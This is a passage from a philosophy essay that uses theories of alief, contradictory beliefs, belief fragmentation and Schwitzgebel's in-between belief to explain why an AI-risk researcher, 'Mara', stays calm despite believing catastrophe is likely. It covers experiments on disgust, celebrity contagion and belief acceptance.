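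Comparing the two cups may explain part of this result. In *Affective reactions and context-dependent processing of negations*, Rubaltelli and Slovic found that people were less attracted to options described by the bad features they lacked than to options described by the good features they had, but only when people saw both kinds side by side. Rozin's subjects had both cups in front of them, so they could compare "not poison" with the more appealing "table sugar". If people who saw only the "not poison" cup were just as reluctant to drink, Gendler's reading would be better supported.

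Gendler also relied on experiments in which words seemed to change people's behaviour without their noticing. In the best known, people who had made sentences from words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "bingo", walked more slowly to the lift. She thought hundreds of studies had put the general phenomenon beyond reasonable doubt. Other researchers later failed to reproduce the slow walking, so the Skywalk and the bottles are better evidence for her theory.

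### Why alief is neither belief nor imagination

Beliefs are supposed to change when the evidence does. But a visitor to the Skywalk may still tremble after learning how much weight the glass will bear, without being mistaken about the glass. This is why Gendler calls alief "arational", meaning that it is neither reasonable nor unreasonable in the way a belief is.

Imagination, like alief, does not have to change with the evidence. But people can mostly choose what they imagine, while nobody can decide to find the Skywalk as dull as a pavement. There is also nothing wrong with imagining something one knows to be false, but Gendler thinks something is wrong when a person's aliefs conflict with her beliefs, because those aliefs make it harder for her to act on what she believes.

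Aliefs also depend on how a person describes or perceives a thing. Someone may know that "not poison" and "safe to consume" apply to the same substances and still react differently to the two labels. Gendler says her fear of the number 13 might not extend to 7 + 6. Similarly, a researcher could react differently to "a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe" and "my daughter will probably, but only probably, reach twenty", even if she knew that the two meant much the same for her daughter.

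Gendler doubts that the alief people have on the Skywalk would disappear if enough were at stake. She imagines that her child is in danger on the far side of a chasm and that the only way across is a glass bridge. She thinks she would cross it, entirely certain that it was safe, and would still shudder. By contrast, the philosopher H. H. Price described a man who avoids walking under ladders but goes under one without a qualm when he is about to miss a train.

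Habit can change an alief. Someone who crossed the glass every morning on her way to work would probably stop hesitating, because she would come to associate the sight of the drop with an uneventful walk. Gendler connects this with Aristotle's view that people become brave by doing brave things. A person can train an alief knowingly, whereas someone who tries to trick himself into a belief has to hide the trick from himself. Argument helps only indirectly, for instance by persuading a person to take the first walk.

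### Rival explanations, and the return of doubt

Before she introduces a new kind of mental state, Gendler rules out more familiar explanations. The visitors to the Skywalk are not trying to deceive others, the way a poker player does by looking glum over a winning hand. They are not deceiving themselves either, as a mother might if she could not admit to herself that her child had committed a crime, because they readily say that the glass is safe.

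Gendler uses a story about herself to rule out forgetting as the explanation. She once flew to a meeting in Baltimore and left her wallet at home in New Haven. A friend lent her cash, and while she was thanking him and explaining that she had no wallet, she was searching her bag for it to put the money away. She could hardly have forgotten that the wallet was in New Haven, because she was thinking about it at that moment.

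All of this carries over to Mara well enough, since she is sincere and stays calm even while she goes through her argument.

Gendler rejects the remaining explanation, doubt, mainly because people in her cases feel no relief when the feared thing fails to happen. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Kendall Walton, a man called Charles shrieks at a green slime that seems to ooze out of a cinema screen towards him. Charles does not go home thinking he was lucky that the slime stayed on the screen. Gendler says that walking on the Skywalk is not like playing Russian roulette, where a person knows there is some chance of disaster and hopes for the best.

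Mara's 40 per cent chance of disaster is like playing Russian roulette with between two and three bullets in a six-chamber revolver. If the ten years pass safely, she will be enormously relieved, with good reason. Gendler's argument against doubt therefore fails in her case, because doubt is part of what Mara believes, and her pension can be explained without an alief.

The frightened walker's alief conflicts with what she believes about the floor under her at that moment. But if Mara has an alief that tonight is an ordinary night, it agrees with her beliefs, as it would for someone standing on the wooden porch, because she thinks a catastrophe on any one night is very unlikely.

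Blumenthal-Barby faces a similar difficulty with patients in *Welcoming the Concept of Alief to Medical Ethics*. She and her colleagues found that many people with advanced heart failure still thought they were on the way to a transplant after receiving formal notice by letter that they were not eligible. She asks whether a patient might believe that the risk of a bad outcome is 70 per cent yet alieve that it will not happen, and might show this by not discussing it or preparing for it. But a patient who accepts that figure also accepts a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the outcome, and people also fail to prepare because they are tired or because no preparation would help.

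Doubt does not, however, explain why Mara is calm when she thinks about the catastrophe itself, or why she is astonished by models she had predicted. If alief helps explain her case, it explains these two reactions.

### A missing alarm, or a response of "carry on"

An alief is a response that occurs in a person, so a lack of fear is not an alief. Saying that Mara's aliefs are out of line with her beliefs could therefore mean either that she has an alief that conflicts with her beliefs or that she lacks one that matches them.

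The simpler diagnosis is that nothing triggers Mara's fear. Her aliefs came from her own experience and her ancestors', neither of which included a hostile superintelligence. Nothing she sees in her office, or thinks of when she goes over the argument in bed, resembles a danger she has learned or inherited a fear of. On this diagnosis, she has no alief about AI, or only a very weak one, so little or no fear supports her belief the way a fear of heights supports a belief about cliffs.

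Gendler's remarks about examples fit this diagnosis. She retells a story from David Hume about the Athenian leader Themistocles, who told the people that he had a plan that would greatly benefit them but that revealing it would ruin it. They sent him to tell Aristides, whose judgment they trusted. The plan was to burn the ships of all the other Greek states, which were in a nearby harbour, to give Athens command of the sea. Aristides reported that nothing could be more advantageous or more unjust, and the Athenians unanimously rejected the plan. Hume was not surprised at their virtue, because they knew of the advantage only in general terms, and he thought the details would have tempted them far more. In Gendler's terms, a particular case can activate aliefs that a general description does not.

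She adds that feelings seem to depend much more on how intense a scene is than on whether a person takes it to be real, imagined or denied. A film can therefore frighten someone more than a true statistic does. "A 40 per cent chance of catastrophe" is like the report from Aristides, because it gives the size of the thing but nothing to picture. Mara knows more than the Athenians did, but mostly as steps in an argument. A commenter on *Striving to Accept* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, recalled an older version of the contrast, the Chinese philosopher Cheng Yi's distinction between knowing that it is dangerous to leave town at night and having been mauled by a tiger.

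The other diagnosis is that Mara's surroundings do trigger a response, and that it is reassuring. She has seen her kettle, her street and her desk on thousands of days when nothing terrible happened. They now activate a response that one might write, in Gendler's style, as "Ordinary day. All well. Carry on." This could be why the thought of catastrophe has so little effect on her. Gendler quotes the psychologist William James, who held that the thought of a movement tends to produce the movement unless an opposing thought is present. Mara's familiar bedroom may prompt such an opposing thought.

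Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, raises a doubt about Gendler's bundles. On the Skywalk, the sight of the drop seems to cause the anxiety, and the anxiety seems to cause the hesitation, so it may be better to explain the behaviour by how these parts interact than by the whole bundle. Mara's case is also easier to describe this way. She represents the danger but doesn't become anxious, either because her representation is too abstract or because something else in the room is calming her.

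### What should happen when a new model appears

The two diagnoses agree that a striking demonstration may frighten Mara and that her fear may fade afterwards, but they differ about the details.

If she was calm only because nothing triggered an alarm, a new model should frighten her to the extent that it looks or sounds like something dangerous, and it should not matter much where she sees it. The fear should fade when she stops looking at it, about as fast in a strange hotel as in her own bed. She would have no particular reason to be astonished, since no opposite response was active beforehand.

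If her surroundings were keeping her calm, the same demonstration should affect her less when she watches it on her laptop in the kitchen than in a crowded hall. If it did affect her, it would interrupt a calm response that was already under way, and she might well feel disbelief as well as fear. Afterwards, she should calm down quickly at home and more slowly in a hotel. Losing her normal surroundings for an unrelated reason, such as a flood, should also make her more afraid of AI. We would have no reason to expect that if she were calm only because an alarm was missing.

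Mara wonders aloud whether this is really happening, which suggests that her surroundings calm her. But she has a bad evening, and needs up to a week to recover, in the same home. Perhaps she keeps remembering the demonstration, and the memory acts as a trigger.

Carlsmith's reports support each diagnosis. When he tried to recall what talk of advanced AI used to conjure up for him, he concluded it was "just a blank". The machine with the human voice gave him something to react to, and the simulated village changed his gut feeling, apparently without any change in his surroundings. These reports suggest that he had lacked a feeling of alarm and that a concrete example supplied it.

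But he also describes his gut as moving from "it's probably fake somehow" to accepting that the thing was real, so his gut already held a view, which the new system upset. He also describes muted reactions in people who meet a feared machine in their usual apartment, as one would expect if familiar things were calming them.

A reader who commented on his essay gives a more striking case, from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. She became convinced that the disease would be a disaster when New York, where she lived, had only a handful of official cases. She urged her university to move its classes online and tried to make her parents careful, but she did not feel the danger. The shock came when the university went online and the world around her began to feel different. She says her experience with AI risk was similar. Her story fits the idea that normal surroundings had been keeping her calm,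 but she may instead have needed a visible sign of the epidemic, which the empty campus provided.

Neither diagnosis predicts Carlsmith's longer-term change. Mara's fear is gone within a week or so, whereas his gut-level worry grew over about six months and apparently lasted. Gendler's remarks about habit might explain the difference, because in those months he met one disturbing system after another, perhaps enough to build a new association between AI and danger. Habit can also have the opposite effect. A researcher who uses a capable model every day to tidy up her code, and comes to no harm, learns to feel calm around it, which could be why Carlsmith also finds that people get used to such things fast.

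Sometimes the fear does not fade when the person goes home. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a student replying to Carlsmith describes how, about six months earlier, he came to believe on a gut level both that he would die one day and what he already thought about AI. He then became depressed and lost much of his motivation to work. He mentions other difficulties in his life and a history of obsessive rumination, and he does not expect everyone to react as he did. His case fits Gendler's view that thoughts can trigger an alief, as sights can, since someone who ruminates can have the triggering thoughts anywhere, including at home.

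Carlsmith does not say how he felt the morning after each encounter or whether his location mattered, the details that would best distinguish the diagnoses. From what he does report, a missing alarm is the simpler explanation of why he felt so little for ten years, but it explains his surprise less well. Both diagnoses may be true of him, and the right diagnosis may differ between researchers. Albahari (2014), who accepts that aliefs exist but thinks they explain less than Gendler claims, suggests something similar about the glass platform, where a person with a phobia of heights may need a different explanation from one who merely hesitates.

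### "Alief" on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Many people who discuss AI risk know the word from LessWrong or its sister site for technical research, the Alignment Forum. *Alief*, an encyclopedia-style entry on both sites, defines an alief as a "belief-like attitude, behavior, or expectation" that can exist alongside a contradictory belief. Its example, which is close to Gendler's own, is a film viewer who is afraid when a monster jumps out of the dark, although he knows that it cannot attack him.

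The entry treats the name "alief" as a pun on the theory that people have a fast, intuitive system of thought (system 1) and a slow, deliberate one (system 2). On this reading, A-liefs belong to system 1 and B-liefs to system 2. Gendler does refer to research in that tradition, but she says she chose the name because alief is associative, automatic and arational. The entry also credits her with "cesire", which it defines as an implicit want that guides quick reactions. She offered that word in a footnote and said she was "utterly agnostic" about what it might refer to.

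Other differences affect what the word can explain. Gendler's alief is a mental state that readies behaviour, not the behaviour itself. An earlier version of the LessWrong entry gave the example of a person who believes that he should be working but has an alief that leads him to procrastinate. Unless someone can say what he is reacting to and what he feels, calling this an alief only renames the procrastination. A commenter on the student's post about gut beliefs writes of trying to "alieve" more in his own abilities while keeping his beliefs about them accurate. Gendler could agree that he might manage this through practice, but not simply by deciding to.

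The most important difference is that the forum definition uses the word "expectation". Under that definition, Mara can believe there is a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe but alieve that life will go on as usual. Her astonishment then makes sense, because what she saw was not what she expected. Gendler sometimes uses the word this way too, as when she says that visitors alieve that the Skywalk is dangerous, and she concedes that this may turn out to be the better usage. In her strict usage, though, an alief is a cluster of image, feeling and readied action, which a person need not regard as true.

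It is hard to see how a cluster of that kind could leave Mara astonished. When Gendler reached for her wallet and didn't find it, she presumably remembered where it was and didn't wonder whether this was really happening. To be astonished by a new model, Mara seems to need some view about what such models can do, and that view can be false. An association between her kettle and feeling calm contains no such view. Mandelbaum argues that once an alief does contain one, there is no good reason to deny that it is a belief.

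## The case against alief, and for contradictory beliefs

Gendler left open whether the representation in an alief has the structure of a sentence. In *Against Alief* (2013), Eric Mandelbaum argues that her theory fails either way.

A thought with propositional content has the structure of a sentence, so it can be true or false and can serve as a premise. Associative content is only a series of ideas that tend to occur together. Someone whose mind goes from salt to pepper to his grandmother's kitchen has not thought anything true or false about them, and no conclusion follows from the series. Mandelbaum asks which kind of content the representation in an alief has, not whether an association links that representation to the alief's other parts. He argues that if the content is propositional, nothing separates an alief from a belief, and that if it is associative, aliefs do differ from beliefs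 but cannot explain the behaviour that led Gendler to propose them.

### Beliefs also frighten people and ready them to act

A man who believes there is a tiger in his bed will be afraid and ready to run, so his belief comes with the same feeling and readiness to act as a typical alief. Beliefs also share the other features on Gendler's list. They can be active without a person noticing, they can be dispositional, and surroundings and bodily states can trigger them, as when a rumbling stomach makes someone realise he is hungry.

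Most beliefs seem much duller than this one. The belief that Lima is the capital of Peru, for example, does not appear to come with any feeling. Mandelbaum replies that it may, citing research suggesting that every concept carries a slight positive or negative feeling, often too faint to notice. These feelings help people choose quickly between things like coffee mugs. He admits that the evidence for this is thin, but his argument does not depend on it. If even some beliefs come with fear and a readied action, those features cannot be what makes aliefs a separate kind of state.

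### Why avoid the bottle and not the window?

Gendler described the content of the alief about the bottle labelled "sodium cyanide" as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid". Mandelbaum asks what the person is supposed to avoid. If the three ideas merely follow one another through her mind, they are no more connected to the bottle than to the window or her left foot, so they don't explain why she avoids only that bottle and what came out of it.

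He compares this with an experiment in which people who had held a warm cup of coffee behaved in a friendlier way. The idea of warmth affected how they treated people in general, not just how they responded to the cup, as one would expect from a mere association. This experiment deserves the same caution as the one about walking slowly to the lift, but bad moods also have general effects and can make someone enjoy the weather, the food and the company less. Fear of the cyanide bottle does not spread to other things in this way. Mandelbaum concludes that people must be thinking something like "that is dangerous cyanide", where "that" refers to the bottle. This thought is false, but it has the structure of a sentence.

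This "binding argument" works well against ideas that pass through the mind unconnected to anything in view. It is weaker if seeing the bottle keeps triggering the ideas. Someone who touches a hot pan pulls away from the pan, rather than from some other object, before having time to think about it. Gendler could say that perception steers people away from the bottle in a similar way. She would find it harder to explain someone who drew conclusions about the bottle after leaving the room, and Mandelbaum's other argument is about conclusions.

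### Washing George Clooney out of a sweater

People seem to draw inferences from their supposed aliefs, which they couldn't do if aliefs were mere associations. Mandelbaum expects that a participant in the cyanide experiment would predict that other people wouldn't want to drink from the bottle either. Her belief that it contains sugar gives her no reason to predict this, so he thinks she must be relying on an unconscious premise that it contains poison. But he is guessing what people would say, and they could make the same prediction by imagining how they would feel with the cup in front of them.

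In a better example from Mandelbaum, some people will pay a lot for clothing that George Clooney has worn, although they would deny that anything of him remains in it. They will pay much less if it has been washed. Mandelbaum thinks they reason unconsciously that the garment contains something of Clooney, that washing removes such things, and that whatever was there must therefore be gone. If they merely associated the garment with Clooney, washing should not weaken the association, because it is still the garment he wore.

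He cites *Celebrity contagion and the value of objects* (Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom, 2011) for this. In that study, people rated how willing they would be to buy a celebrity's sweater. The effect on price comes from a later experiment with 435 people, reported in *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions* (Newman and Bloom, 2014). According to Smithsonian magazine's *Science Explores Our Magical Belief in the Power of Celebrity*, sterilising the sweater lowered what people would bid by 14.5 per cent if they admired its owner and raised it by 17.2 per cent if they despised him.

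The two effects go in opposite directions, which helps Mandelbaum's case. If "sterilised" had just made people think of hospitals, both prices should have fallen. A critic could still say that no reasoning is involved and that washing weakens whatever feeling the owner's name arouses, good or bad. *Transforming Celebrity Objects* (Marchak and Hall, 2017) makes that harder to maintain. People in that study thought that an altered object kept its special worth only if it still had parts the celebrity had touched, as though the touch had left a residue. They seem to have been drawing conclusions from a small theory.

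One of Newman and Bloom's results fits this less well. Moving a sweater to the auction house, where other people would handle it, raised its price by 9.4 per cent if the owner was despised but barely changed it if the owner was admired. It is hard to see why a residue would come off more easily when buyers disliked the person who left it. The 2011 study is also in some doubt. When Chan, Jin and colleagues planned to repeat it in *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, they knew of no published direct replication. The figures they collected from the 2011 study show that physical contact had a clear effect on willingness to buy for admired celebrities, but the effect for despised ones was too weak to be statistically significant.

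Still, the experiments make it fairly likely that some of the states Gendler would call aliefs take part in inference, though they do not show that all of them do. A visitor's trembling on the Skywalk might involve no inference, in which case "alief" would cover two quite different things.

### A way out for Gendler

Mandelbaum says he would accept aliefs as a new kind of state if someone found a case in which a person's belief changed with the evidence while her alief, which also had propositional content, changed only through habit. The alief must have propositional content because an association isn't true or false, so finding one that didn't respond to evidence would prove nothing.

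Gendler thinks that beliefs respond to evidence and aliefs do not. Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, describes it as a widely held view that a state must respond to evidence in some way to count as a belief. Mandelbaum doubts that beliefs respond so readily to evidence. People who read mixed evidence on a question they care about can become more confident of what they already thought. If beliefs can resist evidence in this way, then resistance to evidence alone does not show that a state is not a belief.

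Nagel points out that gut responses sometimes follow the evidence fairly well. In the card game with the ruinous decks, ordinary players began to sweat slightly before drawing from those decks, and to avoid them, while they still could not say what was wrong. Most could not explain the problem until about the eightieth card. Other researchers think the players knew more early on than the experimenters' questions revealed, but agree that such knowledge can guide a choice without conscious thought.

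Carlsmith's gut feeling that a new system was probably fake looks like a belief, because it could be true or false and it went away when he met evidence against it. But it responded to what he saw and heard for himself and hardly at all to arguments, which is not how Gendler describes either belief or alief.

### Other objections, and a defence

Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Nagel suggests that visitors to the Skywalk, for example, may want to stay alive so strongly that the mere appearance of danger moves them. Other critics think Gendler's examples are too varied for one explanation, and would explain some by perception, others by imagination, and the rest by belief or desire. Another objection is that alief seems necessary only if one assumes that all behaviour must come from something like a belief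 paired with something like a desire, and then looks for a substitute when the belief is missing.

Nagel also discusses people with a phobia of spiders. On several tests of automatic association, they respond to spiders no more negatively than other people do. The difference seems to be that other people can override the response. Alief may therefore not explain the phobia, even though it seems an ideal case, since people with the phobia know that it is irrational. Something similar could be true of AI researchers. Mara and a frightened colleague might have the same automatic responses to a new model and differ only in how well they control them. Alief would then not explain why only one of them sleeps.

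One defence of alief accepts that aliefs must have propositional content but holds that this content is only partly structured. The parts of a belief can be recombined freely, so anyone who can think that the dog is in the garden and the cat is on the roof can also think that the cat is in the garden. On this defence, the parts of an alief can be recombined only to a limited extent. An alief could then be about a particular bottle and support a few simple inferences without being as versatile as a belief. If Mara has an alief of this sort, she might infer from it that tomorrow will be ordinary because today is, but not draw any conclusion about house prices in 2035. One could investigate which inferences her sense of normality supports.

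### Believing both

In a footnote, Mandelbaum says he suspects that the states behind Gendler's cases are ordinary beliefs that people acquired without reasons and hold unconsciously. On this view, the person in front of the cyanide bottle believes both that it contains sugar and that it contains cyanide. Gendler introduced alief partly to avoid attributing contradictory beliefs to people.

Holding contradictory beliefs sounds less strange once one distinguishes two ways of being inconsistent. A person might have two separate beliefs, one that the bottle contains poison and another that it does not. Or she might have a single belief that the bottle both does and does not contain poison. Hardly anyone has a single belief like that, because it is obviously absurd. Two separate beliefs are much easier to hold, because she may never consider them together.

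It is harder to explain how she came to believe that it was cyanide when she saw the experimenter pour in the sugar. Mandelbaum argues in his dissertation, *The Architecture of Belief* (2010), and again in *Thinking is Believing* (2014), that people believe whatever they think of. He takes from Spinoza the view that understanding a claim already involves believing it, and that rejecting it is a further step, which takes effort and may never happen. The usual view, which he associates with Descartes, is that a person first understands a claim and then accepts it, rejects it or suspends judgment.

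He treats belief as a matter of degree, so people can believe an idea without being certain of it. On his account, when people entertain an idea, their credence in it rises automatically, and often unconsciously, to a level that would normally affect what they do, given suitable desires. Their assertions depend instead on what he calls endorsement, which he regards as a conscious choice. Someone can therefore believe something, in his sense, while sincerely denying it.

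### The evidence on believing whatever one thinks of

In the best-known experiment, people learned the meanings of invented words from sentences such as "A suffa is a cloud". After each sentence, a screen showed whether it was true or false, and sometimes a tone sounded and they had to press a button as fast as possible. Without the tone, they later judged about 55 per cent of both the true and the false sentences correctly. With it, they judged 58 per cent of the true sentences correctly but only 35 per cent of the false ones, often remembering false sentences as true. If accepting and rejecting a sentence took the same kind of effort, the tone should have interfered with both. Mandelbaum concludes that people had accepted each sentence at once and that the tone kept them from going back to reject it.

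In another experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fakes in 25 pairs. The experimenters told some of them that they had got 24 right and others that they had got 7, then later explained that the scores were made up. People who had received high scores still thought they were better than average at the task, and people who had received low scores thought they were worse. The scores influenced people even when other researchers warned them beforehand that the scores would be false, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on forming a reasonable belief and then finding it hard to drop.

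Personality questionnaires provide some further support. People who tend to answer "yes" to everything finish faster than others, and people say "yes" more often when they also have to pick out piano notes from background music. The theory might also explain why a label reading "not poison" put people off. Mandelbaum thinks people understand a denial by first forming the thought it denies, so they would briefly believe the cup held poison.

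There are other ways to read these results. The tone may have made people forget the word "false" without making them believe anything. If they later recognised the sentence and had to guess, "true" was a sensible guess, since most sentences people read are meant to be true. They also didn't know what a suffa was, so they knew nothing that contradicted the sentence. Tobias Richter and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who already knew enough to recognise a statement as false could reject it quickly, even while distracted. That is difficult to reconcile with the idea that rejection always takes a separate effort. Steinberg notes that researchers have disputed the theory for decades. The evidence makes it plausible that people tend to accept unfamiliar claims by default, which is a much weaker claim than that they believe everything they think of.

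The stronger claim would also apply too widely to explain Mara's case. She would believe in catastrophe because she thinks about it for a living, but so would a colleague who reads the same papers and considers them nonsense, at least until he made the effort to reject each claim. Mara would also come to believe in her own retirement whenever she pictured it. Everyone in the building would hold both beliefs to some degree, and we would still need to know why Mara's affect her as they do.

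However, Mara could have contradictory beliefs even if this theory is false. Unlike the belief that sugar is cyanide, the belief that life will go on is supported by thousands of uneventful days. She could have formed it in the ordinary way as a child, and never fully revised it when she accepted the argument about AI.

### Beliefs in separate compartments

Mara could hold both beliefs without giving one up if her mind keeps them in separate compartments, a view philosophers call fragmentation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on belief, contrasts this with the view that all of a person's beliefs form a single web, in which a change to any of them can affect the rest. Under fragmentation, a change in one compartment need not affect the others, even where logic requires it. The same belief may also be in several compartments at once, so both of Mara's could contain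 her address and her sister's name, and conflict only in their beliefs about the future.

David Lewis illustrated this with a mistake of his own. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but he relied on different ones in different situations and never used all three together. When he did, he immediately concluded that both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

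Agustín Rayo and Adam Elga describe the compartments in terms of what a person can use her information for. Many people asked for an English word that ends in "mt" cannot think of one, though they would agree immediately that "dreamt" is such a word. They can use the information to check an answer but not to find one. Similarly, Mara might have her 40 per cent estimate available when someone asks about AI but not when she is filling in a form from the bank.

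Andy Egan has argued that a divided mind can be an advantage. If people form some beliefs quickly and gullibly, it is safer for those beliefs to guide only part of what they do until other beliefs have had a chance to correct them. This would make Mandelbaum's theory easier to accept, because believing every passing thought would be less dangerous if most of those beliefs had little influence.

Fragmentation needs an account of what makes a compartment active. The trigger might be a place, the company, the task, or the wording of a question. Without such an account, anyone could explain whatever Mara did by saying that the matching compartment must have been active. The explanation is useful only if it lets us predict which situations will bring out which belief.

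### Mara at work and at home

The simplest proposal is that Mara has two beliefs, one active at work and the other at home. At work she believes there is a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, and at home she believes life will go on. Her estimate at work already implies a 60 per cent chance that life will go on, so the two beliefs contradict each other only if she is more confident than that at home. She would have to be nearly sure, with a credence of perhaps 0.98.

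This explains her astonishment, which alief could not easily explain. If she believes at home that machines can't do such things, a demonstration proves that belief false, even if she accurately predicted the result at work. Carlsmith's remark that "singularity" belongs to a part of his mind he keeps for certain conversations suggests a similar division. Her recovery also makes some sense, because each ordinary day afterward seems to confirm that life is going on.

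It is less clear why the next model should astonish her again. If the first demonstration corrected her belief about machines in general, she should be less surprised by the second. Perhaps it corrected only her belief about that machine. Carlsmith's gut-level expectations did change, over about six months, so a belief of this kind may need a lot of correcting.

Her bedtimes are harder to explain with two contradictory beliefs. She goes over the argument in bed, at home, and stays calm. If being at home activated only the reassuring belief, she should have trouble taking the argument seriously there. She doesn't, so the place cannot be what switches her from one belief to the other. Someone defending the two beliefs could say that both are active in bed, one guiding her reasoning and the other her feelings. But in Mandelbaum's own example, a belief about a tiger brings fear with it, and that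 leaves unexplained why her belief about catastrophe brings so little. The likely reason, based on the experiments on fear, is that the danger is hard to picture and seems far off. That explanation works just as well if she has only one belief.

Mara also differs from Lewis in that he changed his mind as soon as he put his beliefs together, while she has put hers together many times and still holds both. Her friend has asked her outright whether she believes the 40 per cent, and she has wondered about her own astonishment. If her beliefs were merely kept apart, this should have been enough to resolve the conflict. For the conflict to survive, her belief that life will go on must be the kind that resists correction even when she attends to it, as people's opinions of their skill at telling real suicide notes from fake ones did.

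### Planning for a daughter's school

Beliefs support inferences, so we can test whether Mara's sense of normality is a belief by looking at what she infers from it. Suppose she has a six-year-old daughter and is thinking of moving house. She reasons that her daughter will start secondary school in five years, that the best school in the area takes the children who live nearest, and that houses around it are getting more expensive, so the family should move soon. Her reasoning needs a premise about the future. The calm she has come to associate with her kettle and her street cannot supply one, and even a partly structured alief probably could not.

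But her stated probability can supply it. If the yearly risk is constant, a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten years implies about a 77 per cent chance of surviving five. That is ample reason to think about schools, especially since her daughter will be badly off if the world survives and nobody has planned for it. So the house move shows that Mara has some belief about the future that she can reason from, but not that she has a second belief that contradicts the first.

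Telling the two explanations apart requires a decision on which 60 per cent and near certainty lead to different choices. Suppose the school sells parents a non-refundable credit for £1,000 of the fees due in ten years. At 4 per cent bank interest, £676 today would grow to £1,000 by then, so a parent who was sure of the future should be willing to pay up to £676. Mara estimates only a 0.6 chance that the bill will ever arrive, so she should pay no more than about £405. If the school asked for £550, a parent who was sure of the future should accept and Mara should refuse.

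One answer from her would not be very informative, since she might like to get bills out of the way or expect her daughter to change schools. A better test would make the offer to a group of researchers who give estimates like hers. Half would receive it at home among other household papers, with no mention of AI, and half at work after a meeting about AI risk. Other reasons for paying or not paying should be similar in both groups. If each researcher has a single credence, the two groups should be willing to pay about the same amount. If they have a different belief at home, the group at home should be willing to pay clearly more.

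Even then, a sceptic could say that the researchers at home had only forgotten about AI while they dealt with the post. Elga and Rayo might answer that this is what they mean by fragmentation: having information but being unable to use it for the task in hand. To help settle whether anything more was going on, the experimenters could ask the group at home to write down their estimates of catastrophe and then look at the offer again. If they lowered their price to about £405, forgetting would be enough to explain the higher one, without a contradictory belief. If they wrote down 40 per cent and still offered £650, they would be relying on some other view of the future even with their own estimate in front of them.

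## In-between belief: having part of the profile

Suppose that in the school-fee experiment Mara would pay £650 on some evenings and only £405 on others, and that she would pay more when she was tired. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, defends a view on which we know what Mara believes about AI once we have a full account of how she tends to act, feel and reason about it. There may be nothing more to know, even if we still can't say yes or no when someone asks whether she believes the 40 per cent. Someone who thinks of beliefs as things the mind stores would still want to know which belief lay behind each answer.

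### Ryle's skater

The idea goes back to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he asked what it is to believe that the ice is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this will say so, agree with others who say so, object when others deny it, and draw conclusions from it. Ryle thought the believer also tends to skate carefully, warn other skaters, shudder, and "dwell in imagination on possible disasters". Mara does most of the talking and reasoning on Ryle's list, but she doesn't shudder and hardly imagines the disaster.

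Schwitzgebel turned this into a general account. Each belief has a dispositional profile, the cluster of tendencies that people are apt to associate with it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go there when she wants one, feel surprised if she finds none, and be ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. The profile thus includes tendencies in action, conscious experience and thought. To believe something is to match its profile closely enough, in the respects that matter at the time. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient. Even a feeling of assent is not enough, since people can assent to a sentence they don't fully understand. He compares believing something to having a hot temper, which is nothing more than a tendency to flare up at small provocations, cool down slowly, and so on.

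Ryle's skater is sure about the ice, whereas Mara thinks a catastrophe somewhat less likely than not. Schwitzgebel says that the match to a profile weakens as confidence falls. A host who is only fairly confident about the beer will offer to check, and won't be very surprised to find none. So we shouldn't expect Mara to resemble a person who is certain of catastrophe. But some parts of the profile probably weaken faster than others. A skater who gave the ice a 40 per cent chance of breaking would say only that it might break, but he would stay on the bank. If the results of the electric-shock experiments apply here, the thought of falling through would frighten him about as much as it would at 90 per cent.

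### Excuses and their limits

People often don't act as a belief would lead us to expect, yet we still think they hold it. A skater may not warn the others because the sun in his eyes keeps him from seeing them, or because he would enjoy watching them fall in. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Joe doesn't offer his guest a beer because he is stingy. These are excusing conditions, since a profile describes what a believer does when other things are equal, just as we can say that Los Angeles traffic slows at five o'clock on weekdays without mentioning public holidays and freak snowstorms.

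If there were no limits on excuses, they could save any claim about what a person believes. A man might race across the lake, laugh at warnings and plan a party on the ice, and his friends could excuse each action separately and still insist that he believed the ice was thin. Schwitzgebel doubts that any formula separates good excuses from bad ones, but he thinks two considerations guide us. The first is how much of the profile the failure affects. Joe will get himself a beer when the guest goes home, so his silence tells us little about the rest of his profile. If he had denied having any beer, with no reason to lie, we would expect him to depart from the profile in other ways too, perhaps by driving to the shop to buy some. The second is how much the failure matters to whoever is asking what the person believes.

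In a later paper, *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he argues that if excuses have limits, some people must have part of a profile and no excuse for lacking the rest. Because no sharp line separates these people from full believers, "believes" is a vague word, like "honest" or "stable". In one of his examples, Villia is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. In another, his own computer rarely crashes unless he has just printed something. He can call it stable when his son wants to play games on a plane, but not when a friend wants to print her dissertation. A careful description would specify when the computer crashes. Similarly, he thinks a careful description of some people would list the tendencies they have without settling whether they believe. He calls such people in-between believers.

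### Juliet, Ben and Kaipeng

Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely and well that all races are equally intelligent. But on the first day of term, her black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when one of them makes a good point than when a white or Asian student does, and her bias affects her grading. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but he still drives towards it the next two mornings. He also persuades his wife to fetch the dry cleaning, forgetting that his new route goes past the shop.

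Kaipeng's case is the closest to Mara's. The Stoics have convinced him that death is not bad. He repeatedly judges this to be so, and he can recite the arguments and fully accepts them as he does. But he trembles on the battlefield, and not just because he expects pain. He is sorry when a good person dies, and not only for the people left behind. He takes trouble to stay alive, partly for reasons other than duty. Schwitzgebel says Kaipeng mostly acts and reacts just like someone who considers death bad.

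Kaipeng is afraid despite saying there is nothing to fear. Mara is the reverse, since she says there is a great deal to fear but is calm. Gendler's theory had trouble with her case, because a missing response is not an alief. Schwitzgebel's account covers both cases without adjustment, because a profile can lack a response that belongs there or include one that doesn't. Mara does have more of the profile that fits her stated view than Kaipeng has of his. She has given her working life to the danger she talks about, whereas Kaipeng has kept little of the Stoic's profile except the arguments.

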